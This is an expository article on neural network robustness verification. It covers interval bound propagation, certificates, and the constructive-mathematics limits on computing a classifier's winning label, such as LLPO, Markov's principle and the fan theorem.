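# Certified top-k sets and unique-winner claims for neural classifiers under bounded input perturbation

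## What does it mean to certify a classifier's answer?

A neural classifier is a function, learned from examples, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one label from a fixed list. Certifying its answer for a given input means proving that it gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of that one. Computer scientists call this property local robustness and the work of proving it neural network verification. Proofs are needed because a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a network give a wrong label with high confidence.

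### Scores, labels and nearby inputs

In the usual notation, given in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a neural classifier is a function f that takes a vector of d real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a vector of k real numbers, one for each label. These k numbers are the logits, the raw scores before any normalisation. The classifier reports the argmax, the label with the largest logit. Many networks also apply softmax, which replaces each logit z with exp(z) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the scores are positive and add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the labels because the exponential function is increasing and the divisor is the same for every label, so a proof about which label wins can use the logits alone.

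When two logits tie for first place, the argmax gives two labels instead of one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines the predicted class as the index of the largest output and assumes that there are no ties. This assumption is usually harmless for a single input but less so for a whole region of inputs, because logits vary continuously with the input, and any path between inputs with different labels contains a point where two leading logits are equal.

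A norm measures the size of a change to an input, and so determines which inputs count as nearby. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, while the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every input whose distance from x₀, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. Under ℓ∞, each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others, so the ball is exactly a box with one interval per pixel. Under ℓ2 the ball is round, and Albarghouthi points out that no box matches it exactly, because even the smallest box around a disc includes four corners outside the disc. For an image of 784 pixels, a corner of the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball is √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. A proof for the box also covers the ball, but it must hold for many inputs outside the ball as well.

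Testing cannot settle a claim about such a ball. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If brightness is a real number, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.1 around an image contains infinitely many images. If a computer stores brightness in 256 levels, the ball is finite, but each pixel can still take at least 26 values, so the ball contains more than 10^1,100 images.

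A directed search is better than random sampling at finding misclassified images, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most weakens the correct answer and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. With 200 steps and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found another image, within the same distance, that the network labels "two".

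### Carrying a whole ball through the network

Verification analyzes whole sets of inputs instead of running the network on single inputs. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the method that requires the least computation is interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound and carries these bounds through each operation in turn. The result is an enclosure for each logit, which is an interval guaranteed to contain the logit's value at every point of the ball.

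The simplest networks consist of two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. Its output is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each input with a negative weight is at its upper bound, and largest when these bounds are swapped. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval.

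Consider a toy classifier with two inputs, two neurons and two labels, A and B:

- logit of A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- logit of B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

At the input (0.6, 0.4), the logits are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so A wins. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around this input, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Before its ReLU, the first neuron is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. The second is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0, so the enclosures are [0.5, 1.1] for A and [0, 0.3] for B. A wins at every point in the ball because its lowest possible logit exceeds B's highest.

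Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation more efficiently. They pass the midpoint of each interval through the linear layer like an ordinary input, and multiply the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. Here the first neuron has midpoint 0.8 and half-width (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives [0.5, 1.1] again. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

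The enclosures and the intermediate intervals that lead to them form a certificate, which is finite data that a machine can use to check a claim about the whole ball. The person who checks it need not trust the program that found it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker, built in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. An outside program may supply the intervals by any method. The checker recomputes each interval from the ones that feed into it and rejects a supplied interval that is narrower than the recomputed one can justify. For a linear classifier of small digit images that labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, the checker certified 318 of the 360 at ε = 0.02, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, gives weaker assurance because its certificate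 holds only with high probability.

### When the check fails

If we widen the ball in the toy example to ε = 0.2, the same steps give [0.2, 1.4] for A's logit and [0, 0.5] for B's. These intervals overlap, so comparing them no longer proves that A wins. But A still wins everywhere in the larger ball. Where the second neuron is positive, A's logit exceeds B's by x₁ + 0.1, which is at least 0.5. Elsewhere, B's logit is zero and A's is at least 0.2.

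The overlap comes from combining values that never occur for the same input. A's logit is lowest at (0.4, 0.6) and B's is highest at (0.8, 0.2), but the intervals don't record which input produced which value. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval calculation returns [−1, 1].

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Interval checking is sound because each interval contains every value its logit can take, but it is incomplete, as the larger ball showed. It returns "certified" or "not certified", never "false", because intervals can overlap either when the claim is false or when it is true but the bounds are too loose. Showing that a claim is false requires a counterexample, which is an actual input in the ball with a different label. The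 verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* can therefore report a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive run. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete algorithm as one that ends with a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

Loose bounds can leave true claims uncertified. George and colleagues ran several methods on the same 30 queries about MNIST networks. Plain intervals proved none of them. CROWN proved six, because it bounds each value by linear functions of the input and so keeps some of the connections between values that intervals lose. An external program using an optimised form of CROWN reported success on 13, but their system counts these as proved only after Lean has replayed them. So plain intervals failed to certify at least six true claims, with the small reservation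 that the checker ran these queries in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds.

There is a standard way to turn an incomplete method into a complete one. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes, verifiers place incomplete bounds inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits a problem that fails into smaller ones and tries again. On the toy example at ε = 0.2, cutting the range of each input in half is enough:

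| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Enclosure for A | Enclosure for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | [0.4, 1.0] | [0, 0.3] |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | [0.2, 0.8] | [0, 0.1] |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | [0.8, 1.4] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | [0.6, 1.2] | [0, 0.3] |

A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound in every row, so the claim holds on all four quarters and hence on the whole ball.

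For ReLU networks, one can also split on the neurons, treating each as either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and there are finitely many combinations of states, so the search must end. It may take a very long time, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations and exact checking is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou always reaches a conclusion on its networks, but these have a single layer of ten neurons. In practice, a complete method with a time limit is incomplete, because it can run out of time before reaching an answer. With larger networks, Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per test image, fell back on a looser method when time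 ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable if neither method reached a conclusion. Their published error rates may therefore be too high, which is safer than being too low.

### Numbers that a computer can only approach

The toy example used short decimals, which a computer can store and compare exactly. Real numbers in general can't be stored as exact decimals. For example, networks that use exponentials produce numbers like exp(0.1), whose decimal expansion never ends or repeats. A computer can instead store a procedure that computes a fraction as close to the number as requested, such as 1.105 for an error below one thousandth or 1.105171 for an error below one millionth.

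Much of the analysis of networks still works after this change. We can compute a sum or a ReLU to a given accuracy by requesting slightly more accurate inputs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) also gives an algorithm, with a proof of computability, for the Lipschitz constant of a feed-forward network. This constant is the greatest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. For a broad class of networks, the algorithm gives results to any desired accuracy.

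Comparing two numbers is harder than approximating them. Let d be one logit minus another, and suppose the procedure has returned a fraction within 0.001 of d. If the fraction is 0.25, d is positive. If it is 0.0004, d may be positive, negative or zero, and the program must compute a better approximation. If d is not zero, the program can determine its sign and stop once the error bound is smaller than half of |d|. If d is exactly zero, no approximation can rule out either sign, so the program keeps refining forever.

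A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer. It is semidecidable if some procedure never gives a wrong answer and always halts when the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The search just described makes "is d greater than zero?" semidecidable. For two fractions the question is decidable, because a computer can bring them to a common denominator and compare them. This is why complete verifiers can exist for ReLU networks whose weights are fractions. Stopping the search after a fixed number of refinements gives a sound but incomplete checker, which returns "certified" if the search has found a positive lead by then and "not certified" otherwise.

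When the top labels are nearly tied, a program may keep refining its bounds without certifying a single label, because any one label's lead over the others may be too small to prove with the current bounds or may not exist. A claim that the winner belongs to a small named set of labels doesn't require ranking the labels in that set, so it may be provable even when a claim for a single label is not.

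## Why can the winning label not always be computed?

A program that searches for the sign of the difference between two logits runs forever when they are equal. A classifier doesn't strictly need the sign, since either label is a correct answer at a tie. Even with that freedom, no program can name a winning label for every pair of real numbers, although a very short one can compute the winning score.

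### The largest score and the label that has it

Suppose a program can request each logit to any accuracy and receives a fraction within the requested error. To compute the value of the largest logit to within 0.001, it requests every logit to within 0.001 and returns the largest fraction it receives. This fraction is at most 0.001 above the true maximum, because no fraction is more than 0.001 above its own logit. It is at most 0.001 below the maximum, because it is at least as large as the fraction for the largest logit, which is within 0.001 of the maximum. The same steps work for any other error, so the maximum is computable.

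But the steps don't show which label has the largest logit. If the fractions are 1.0004 for A and 0.9997 for B, the largest logit is within 0.001 of 1.0004, but either label could have it.

Suppose a program P always halts and names a label with the largest logit. Run it on two labels, A and B, whose procedures return 0 for every requested error. P halts after finitely many requests, so let δ be the smallest error it requested, and suppose it names A. Now change B's procedure to return δ when the requested error is smaller than δ, and 0 otherwise. This procedure correctly approximates the number δ, because 0 is within δ of it. P never requested an error smaller than δ, so it receives the same answers as before and names A again. But A's logit is 0 and B's is now δ, so P is wrong. If P names B in the first run, the same change to A's procedure makes it wrong.

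P would still fail if it could read the source code of the two procedures. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write two procedures that have access to their own code and to P's. To compute its number to within 1/2ⁿ, each procedure runs P on the pair for up to n steps and returns 0 if P has not halted by then. If P halted at step s, the procedure for the number P named returns 0 and the other returns 1/2ˢ. So if P halts, it has named the smaller number, and if it never halts, both numbers are 0 and P has failed to answer.

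### A principle that constructive mathematicians do without

In ordinary mathematics, any two real numbers a and b trivially satisfy a ≤ b or b ≤ a. In constructive mathematics, a proof of this statement must include a method for finding out which of the two holds. Read this way, the statement is called the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO). Such a method could pick a winner between any two labels A and B with logits a and b, choosing B if it returned a ≤ b and A if it returned b ≤ a. No program can do that, so constructive mathematicians don't assume LLPO. Some schools prove it false from extra principles, such as the assumption that every infinite sequence is computable. Others leave it undecided because they want their theorems to hold in ordinary mathematics as well, where LLPO is true.

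The word "omniscience", which goes back to the mathematician Errett Bishop, makes more sense in another version of the principle. For an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that contains at most one 1, this version of LLPO states that either all the even-numbered terms are zero or all the odd-numbered terms are. Anyone who could see the whole sequence would know which, but a person who reads it term by term may see only zeros and never learn whether a 1 is coming, or whether it would be in an even or odd position.

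The two versions are equivalent. Given such a sequence, let a be the sum of (nth term)/2ⁿ over the even values of n, and b the same sum over the odd values. At most one of these numbers is positive. If a ≤ b, then a can't be the positive one, so all the even-numbered terms are zero. Similarly, if b ≤ a, all the odd-numbered terms are zero. Conversely, given two real numbers a and b, we can build a sequence by approximating a − b to within 1/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The terms are zero until an approximation exceeds its error bound in absolute value. The sequence then has a single 1, in an even-numbered place if that approximation is positive and an odd-numbered place if it is negative, and only zeros after that. If all the even-numbered terms are zero, no approximation showed that a was larger, so a ≤ b. A tie between logits corresponds to the all-zero sequence.

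LLPO is called "lesser" because it is weaker than the limited principle of omniscience, which states that every real number is either zero or different from zero. A method for deciding which of the two holds would detect ties, which is more than a classifier needs. Such a method is also unavailable, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary real number is zero, as Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) recall in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*. Some constructive mathematicians also decline to assume Markov's principle, which states that a search ends if it cannot run forever.

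### Classifiers on a connected set of inputs

The argument against P used numbers chosen to make it fail, whereas a trained network is a single fixed function. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* contains a short proof that the same problem arises for fixed functions. If a classifier is continuous and gives exactly one label to every input in a box, the inputs with a given label form an open set, meaning that each has a small region around it with the same label. If the classifier used two or more labels, these sets would divide the box into separate open pieces. A box is connected, so it cannot be divided this way, and the classifier must be constant.

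The winning label cannot always be computed because every computable function is continuous. When a program halts with a label, it has used only finitely many approximations of the input, and those approximations also fit every sufficiently close input. If the label depends only on the input, the program must give those inputs the same label. A non-constant classifier on a box is therefore not computable, whatever rule it uses to break ties.

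For some networks, a program can always name a winning label. In the toy network with logits ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for A and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) for B, A's logit is at least as large as B's for all inputs between 0 and 1, so a program that always prints "A" is correct. A program can also succeed when the labels tie over a wide region. Suppose A's logit is ReLU(−x − 1) and B's is ReLU(x − 1), so both are zero for x between −1 and 1. A program can approximate x by a fraction to within 0.5, then name A if the fraction is negative and B otherwise. It always names a winner, because the fraction can have the wrong sign only when x is within 0.5 of zero, where the labels tie. For x near 0, different approximations of the same input may lead to different labels, so the program does not compute a function of the input, and the continuity argument doesn't apply to it. The obstacle arises where inputs on which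 A strictly wins directly border inputs on which B strictly wins.

Boche and colleagues prove that a classifier is computable exactly when membership in each class is semidecidable among the allowed inputs. Semidecidability gives each class a search that halts if and only if the input belongs to that class. Running these searches in parallel computes the label, because every input belongs to some class and so one search must halt. In their example, one class is the interval from 0 to 1, the other is the interval from 2 to 3, and no other inputs are allowed. Checking whether the input is above or below 1.5 gives the class. If the allowed inputs form a connected region such as a cube, only constant classifiers are computable.

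They also state that a classifier is never computable if the distance between two of its classes is zero, which is too strong as worded. If the classes are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and 1 itself is not an allowed input, the distance is zero, but comparing an input with 1 always finishes, so the label can be computed. The classifier is not computable when an allowed input lies on the border between two classes.

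The failure comes from the classifier's last step, which turns scores into classes. Boche and colleagues point out that only this step is discontinuous, since the part of the network that computes the scores is continuous. One remedy is to let the last step return several labels. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* does this with maps that take a closed set of inputs and return a set of labels containing every label the classifier gives there. Such a map is robust if enlarging the input set by a small enough amount adds no label to the result. Every classifier on a box has a tightest robust map. For a given set of inputs, this map returns the labels that occur in every enlargement of the set, however small.

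In the paper's example, a classifier takes one input x between −1 and 1 and gives the label c₁ when x ≤ 0 and c₂ when x > 0. The tightest robust map returns {c₁} for negative x, {c₂} for positive x and {c₁, c₂} at x = 0. It includes c₂ at 0, even though the classifier gives c₁ there, because inputs arbitrarily close to 0 get c₂. The paper also proves that every robust map for a non-constant classifier returns more than one label for at least one input.

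When a classifier picks the label with the largest logit, all the labels in such a set are tied at x, because the logits are continuous and a label that wins at points arbitrarily close to x can't be behind at x. In typical applications the borders have zero volume, so the tightest map gives a single label for almost every input. But whether the tightest map can be computed is an open problem in general, and according to the paper, practical methods will probably return several labels over wider regions.

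### "No answer" as a possible output

Boche and colleagues show that adding an "unknown" label for the difficult inputs does not solve the problem. The enlarged classifier still gives exactly one label to every point of a connected region and is not constant, so it is not computable. The extra label replaces the border between A and B with two borders, one between A and "unknown" and one between "unknown" and B. Crook, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, make a similar point with a photograph of a cat that someone damages step by step. If "undecided" were a definite class, there would be a computable exact point at which the picture stops showing a cat.

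Crook and colleagues solve this by adding an output ⊥, pronounced "bottom", which stands for no information. A program outputs ⊥ by running forever without printing a label. The continuity argument then no longer applies, because the inputs that lead to ⊥ don't have to form an open set. A box can consist of two separate open pieces and the border between them, though not of the two pieces alone. For a classifier that separates two classes with a plane, they assign one label to each side and ⊥ to the plane. For neural networks, they name a label only if its normalised score is above a chosen threshold of at least 0.5.

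With this threshold, the output is ⊥ in many cases where a program could name the winner. For example, if three labels have normalised scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first wins, but the output is ⊥. The program can instead name a label as soon as its approximations of the scores prove that this label's score is strictly higher than every other. This rule is also computable, and its output is ⊥ only when two or more labels tie for first place.

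Crook and colleagues then ask whether the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a ball of radius r around x. They define a function, locallyConstant, with three possible results:

- The result is 1 exactly when the classifier gives the same label, and never ⊥, at every point of the closed ball, which includes the points at distance exactly r.
- The result is 0 exactly when the open ball, which leaves those points out, contains two points with different labels, neither of them ⊥.
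- The result is ⊥ in all other cases.

The function locallyConstant is provably computable if the inputs form a suitable metric space in which all closed balls are compact, as in Euclidean space. The program runs two kinds of search in parallel. The first tries, for each label, to show that every point in the closed ball receives that label. If every point has a small neighbourhood with the label, this search can end because finitely many of those neighbourhoods cover the compact ball. The second looks for a point with each label and halts with 0 when it has found two different labels. If the ball satisfies neither condition, both searches run forever.

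If the rule names a label once its lead is strict, a result of 1 means that the unique-winner claim holds for some label, and a result of 0 means that two different labels each win outright somewhere in the ball. Suppose the logits are −x for c₁ and x for c₂, and the ball is centered at x = 0.5. At radius 0.3 the result is 1, because c₂ is ahead everywhere in the ball. At radius 0.7 the result is 0, because c₁ is ahead at x = −0.1 and c₂ is ahead at the center. At radius 0.5 the program never halts, because the ball includes the tie at x = 0, which rules out 1, but no point where c₁ wins, which rules out 0.

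In the published version of the paper, Crook and colleagues' informal definition compares the label at the centre with labels elsewhere in the ball, whereas their theorem compares any two points in the ball. The two give different results if the centre is a tie. In the last example, a ball around x = 0 contains both labels, so the theorem gives 0, but the informal definition has no label at the centre to compare with. The informal definition also lists a second label at distance exactly r as a reason for ⊥. In Euclidean space, a second label can't appear only at distance r, because any labelled point is surrounded by points with the same label, some of which lie inside the open ball. It can if the inputs are whole numbers, since the open ball of radius 1 around 0 contains only 0, but the closed ball also contains −1 and 1.

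A user can also let the program find the radius. Crook and colleagues show that it can approximate from below the largest radius within which the label stays the same, and from above the smallest radius that reaches a different label. In the example both radii are 0.5, so the program can compute the critical radius to any accuracy, even though it can't answer the question for a ball of exactly that radius. The two radii can differ if the ball reaches a tie well before it reaches a new winner.

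A program that gives up after a fixed number of steps and prints "no answer" always halts. This doesn't contradict the result about the extra label, because whether the program abstains depends on the approximations it receives. Suppose it requests a fraction within 0.001 of x and names a label only if that fraction is more than 0.001 away from zero. If x = 0.0015, the program could receive 0.0006 and abstain, or receive 0.0020 and name c₂.

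Boche and colleagues consider a similar device, an exit flag that would warn users when an approximate method has gone wrong. If the allowed inputs are connected, a flag that always halts and is always right exists only for functions that are computable to the chosen accuracy. For example, they approximate the sign function, which is −1, 0 or 1, by (2/π)arctan(x). A program can confirm that the approximation is good for every x far enough from zero. It can't confirm this at zero, where the approximation is exact, because the approximation is bad at every other input nearby. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will ask for human help whenever computability limits its performance, though they add that it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

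No program can flag every tie between logits and nothing else, but a program can flag every tie if it may also flag some inputs without one. For example, a program that approximates the winning logit's lead to within 0.005, and flags the input whenever the result is below 0.01, will flag every tie and sometimes an input where the lead is small but not zero.

### A label within a tolerance of the best

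If we accept a label whose logit is nearly the largest, a program can always name one. Choose any positive fraction η as the tolerance. The program requests every logit to within η/2 and names the label with the largest fraction, taking the earliest in the list if several fractions are equal. Let A be the label it names, with logit a and fraction p, and let B be any other label, with logit b and fraction q. Then

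a ≥ p − η/2 ≥ q − η/2 ≥ b − η.

The middle step holds because the program chose the largest fraction, and the outer steps hold because each fraction is within η/2 of its logit. So A's logit is at most η below the maximum. If one label's logit exceeds all the others by more than η, the program must name that label. The argument also gives a constructive replacement for LLPO, since for any positive η we can find one of the inequalities a ≤ b + η and b ≤ a + η that holds.

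The label may depend on which approximations of the logits the program uses. If A and B both have a logit of 1 and η is 0.02, any fraction between 0.99 and 1.01 is an acceptable approximation of either logit. Approximating A's logit by 1.004 and B's by 0.997 leads to A, while 0.998 and 1.003 lead to B. No rule can remove this dependence. If the choice depended only on the two logits, it would be a computable, and therefore continuous, function from the plane to two labels, and it would have to be constant because the plane is connected. But a program that always names A is wrong whenever B leads by more than η, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

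The tolerance works because it turns every tie into a band of near-ties in which either answer is acceptable. A rough approximation of x is then enough, as it was for the broad tie between −1 and 1.

A tolerance η also helps with claims about a whole ball. Let m be the smallest value, over the closed ball, of A's logit minus the largest rival logit. If the logits can't change faster than a known rate, a program can compute m to within η/4 by evaluating them on a fine enough grid. If the computed value is at least −3η/4, then m is at least −η, and A is within η of the maximum throughout the ball. Otherwise m is below −η/2, and some rival leads A by more than η/2 at some point. When m lies between −η and −η/2, both conclusions are true and the program may report either.

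Such questions can still take a long time to answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, cite a proof that finding a network's largest or smallest output to within a tolerance is NP-complete. The proof applies to ReLU and smooth networks, provided their activation functions, the non-linear functions applied to each neuron, can't change faster than some fixed rate.

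### Where a program can recognise a tie

The argument against P applies only when the program knows the logits through approximations. If the weights and input of a ReLU network are all rational numbers, every logit is rational too, and a program can recognise a tie. Both conditions matter. For example, the logits −x and x have whole-number weights, but if x is a measurement supplied as a series of ever closer approximations, no program is guaranteed to name the winner.

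Questions about a whole ball are also decidable when its centre and radius are fractions. As Isac and colleagues explain, a ReLU can be defined using only addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers. The ball can be defined this way too, including an ℓ2 ball, where the squared changes sum to at most ε². Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every sentence written in these terms in finite time, including "some point of the ball gives B a logit at least as large as A's". Crook and colleagues note that ⊥ is unnecessary in this setting, although the general procedure is far too slow to use. The program can leave out a final softmax, since only the order of the logits matters.

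Restricting the inputs to finitely many values also makes the winning label computable in principle. Boche and colleagues observe that any classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable, since a program can contain a table of all the answers. For images of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the table would need more than 10^1,888 entries, and the proof doesn't show how to find them. On an unbounded set of whole numbers, some classifiers are still uncomputable.

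Rounding a real-valued problem to a finite one may change the answer. Boche and colleagues prove that if the original function is not computable, no program can decide for every input whether rounding the input to a whole number keeps the error in the answer small enough. A computer can always compare logits stored in finite precision, but rounding may have changed their order.

The winning label is harder to compute for networks with smooth activation functions, even when all their weights and inputs are fractions. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), generally turns a fraction into a number that a program can only approximate. Suppose A's logit is σ(1) + σ(−1) and B's is 1. A program can approximate A's logit ever more closely, but it cannot prove from the approximations alone that the logit equals 1. It can prove this from the identity σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, which holds for every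 x. To recognise every tie this way, a program would need a method for finding all such identities.

Isac and colleagues connect this difficulty to a question that Tarski left open in the 1950s. His decision procedure covers statements about addition, multiplication and order, and he asked whether one still exists when the language also includes the exponential function. They prove that it exists if and only if there is a decision procedure for verifying networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. One direction is straightforward, because the language with the exponential function can define all four of these functions. The equivalence is for networks that may combine all four, so it does not rule out an easier method for networks that use only sigmoids.

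The argument against P proves that no program can exist, but a decision procedure may exist for a smooth network with rational weights and inputs. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that one does if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this unproved conjecture in number theory is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations except those that follow from rules such as exp(a + b) = exp(a)exp(b). In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to halt with a correct answer for such networks. By refining its approximations, a program can still confirm that A scores strictly highest throughout a ball, or that a rival scores strictly higher than A somewhere in it. The unsolved cases are those in which a rival ties with A at some point in the ball but never scores higher.

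## What must be proved before one label is called the unique winner?

A unique-winner claim for label A covers every input in the ball, and A must beat every rival at each of them. Let m(x) be A's logit at the input x minus the highest rival logit there. This margin is continuous because the logits are. There are three ways to state that A wins throughout the closed ball:

- A tie is impossible. For any point x of the ball, assuming that m(x) ≤ 0 leads to a contradiction.
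- A leads at each point. For every x in the ball there is a positive fraction r with m(x) > r, and r may depend on x.
- A leads by a fixed amount. A single positive fraction r satisfies m(x) > r for every x in the ball.

The statement about ties also rules out a rival scoring higher than A. In ordinary mathematics, this extra condition is redundant if A wins at the centre, because m can't become negative without passing through zero. All three statements are also equivalent in ordinary mathematics. In constructive mathematics, each statement on the list is stronger than the one before it, and proving it from the previous one requires an extra principle or extra information about the network.

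### From an impossible tie to a positive lead

A witnessed strict inequality is a proof that a exceeds b, together with a positive fraction smaller than a − b. For example, if A's logit is exp(0.1) and B's is 1.1, approximating exp(0.1) as 1.105 with an error below 0.001 shows that A's logit is above 1.104, so 0.004 is a witness. Constructive mathematicians make such witnesses part of what their notation means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* defines x ≠ 0 to mean that we can find a fraction r with 0 < r < |x|.

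A proof that a tie is impossible may not contain a witness, meaning a specific positive fraction that lies below the margin. Suppose a program searches for a number with some property, and the margin at x is 1/2ⁿ if the search first succeeds at step n, and 0 if it never succeeds. We can compute this margin to within 1/2ᵏ by running the search for k steps. Now suppose someone derives a contradiction from the assumption that the search never succeeds. Then the margin can't be zero, but the proof may give no upper limit for n, and without one we have no witness.

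In *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, Diener (2018) calls a number almost positive if assuming that it is not positive leads to a contradiction. Markov's principle states that every almost positive number is positive. To find the sign of m(x), a program refines its approximation of m(x) until the approximation exceeds its error bound. Half of the excess is then a positive number below m(x), which serves as a witness that m(x) is positive. If the program never stopped, m(x) would be at most zero, which we have already ruled out. Markov's principle lets us conclude that the program stops.

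The principle puts no limit on how long the search runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the search may not finish before the end of the universe, and that most constructive mathematicians are at least suspicious of the principle. They can't derive it from their other assumptions. Schools that identify functions with programs generally accept it. The principle isn't needed for a single input to a ReLU network with rational weights, because a program can compute the margin exactly as a fraction, and if that fraction is positive, half of it is a witness.

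### From a lead at each point to a lead across the ball

In ordinary mathematics, a continuous function on a closed ball attains its minimum. So if A leads at every point, its minimum lead is positive, and half of that minimum serves as r for the whole ball. The ball must be closed. If m(x) = x for all x strictly between 0 and 1, A leads everywhere, but no fixed r works because the lead becomes arbitrarily small near 0.

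This proof needs a point where m is smallest, and no general method finds one. Kawai (2026) proves in *The strength of the minimum principle in constructive reverse mathematics* that "every uniformly continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum" is equivalent to weak Kőnig's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of zeros and ones has an infinite path. That lemma implies LLPO, the principle that would let a program choose a winner between any two logits.

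But we only need to know that the infimum of m, its greatest lower bound, is positive, not where the minimum is. Julian and Richman (1984), in *A Uniformly Continuous Function on [0,1]*, proved that every positive, uniformly continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a positive infimum if and only if a version of Brouwer's fan theorem holds. Diener describes this as the generally accepted first result of constructive reverse mathematics, which studies the principles that theorems need. In 2005, Berger and Ishihara proved the equivalence for compact metric spaces, which include closed balls around images with any number of pixels. Kawai proves the same result from weaker assumptions.

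The fan theorem is about infinite sequences of choices, such as choosing the left or right half each time we cut an interval in two. Suppose that we can decide whether any given finite sequence of choices is marked, and that every infinite sequence has a marked beginning. Then there is a single number N such that every infinite sequence has a marked beginning of at most N choices.

Kawai's proof that the fan theorem gives a positive infimum works by subdivision. After n cuts, a program can compute the infimum of m on a piece accurately enough to establish either that it is below 1/2ⁿ or that it is above 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. It can always establish at least one of these because the ranges overlap. It marks the piece if it finds that the infimum is above 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Any infinite sequence of cuts closes in on a point where m is positive. By continuity, m stays above some positive number on all sufficiently small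 pieces around that point, so the program must eventually mark one of them. The fan theorem then gives a single N such that every sequence reaches a marked piece within N cuts, so m is at least 1/2ᴺ⁺¹ everywhere.

Julian and Richman also showed how this can fail. They assume that one can list all partial functions (functions that may have no value for some inputs) as f₁, f₂, f₃, …. This follows if every function comes from a program. For each m, they mark the sequence fₘ(1), …, fₘ(m) if all these values exist and each is 1 or −1. Every infinite sequence of choices is one of the listed functions, so it has a marked beginning. But there is at most one marked sequence of each length, and a marked sequence of length k is the beginning of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sequences of length n. So at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1 of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n have a marked beginning. For every n, at least one sequence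 of length n therefore has no marked beginning, so no N exists.

Because fₘ(1) might run forever, the construction includes a further step that makes the marking decidable. Julian and Richman then place a point in the plane for every leftover sequence, at height 3⁻ⁿ/2 for a sequence of length n. Their function gives the distance from (x, 0) to this set of points. Its infimum is 0 because the points come arbitrarily close to the axis. It is positive at every x because the sequence of choices leading to x has a marked beginning, which keeps all the points some distance from (x, 0).

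In ordinary mathematics, the function is zero at some input, but no program can compute that input's digits. If a network had this function as its margin, A would lead at every input a program could supply, but there would be no fixed positive amount by which it always led.

Constructive mathematicians therefore disagree about the step from a pointwise lead to a uniform one. Brouwer's intuitionists accept it because they accept the fan theorem. The Russian school, which works only with computable functions, rejects it because of the counterexample. Bishop's followers assume neither the fan theorem nor that all functions are computable, so they can't prove the step. In their older paper, Julian and Richman use "Kőnig's lemma" to mean the statement about bounded depth that Kawai calls the fan theorem, not the stronger principle about infinite paths.

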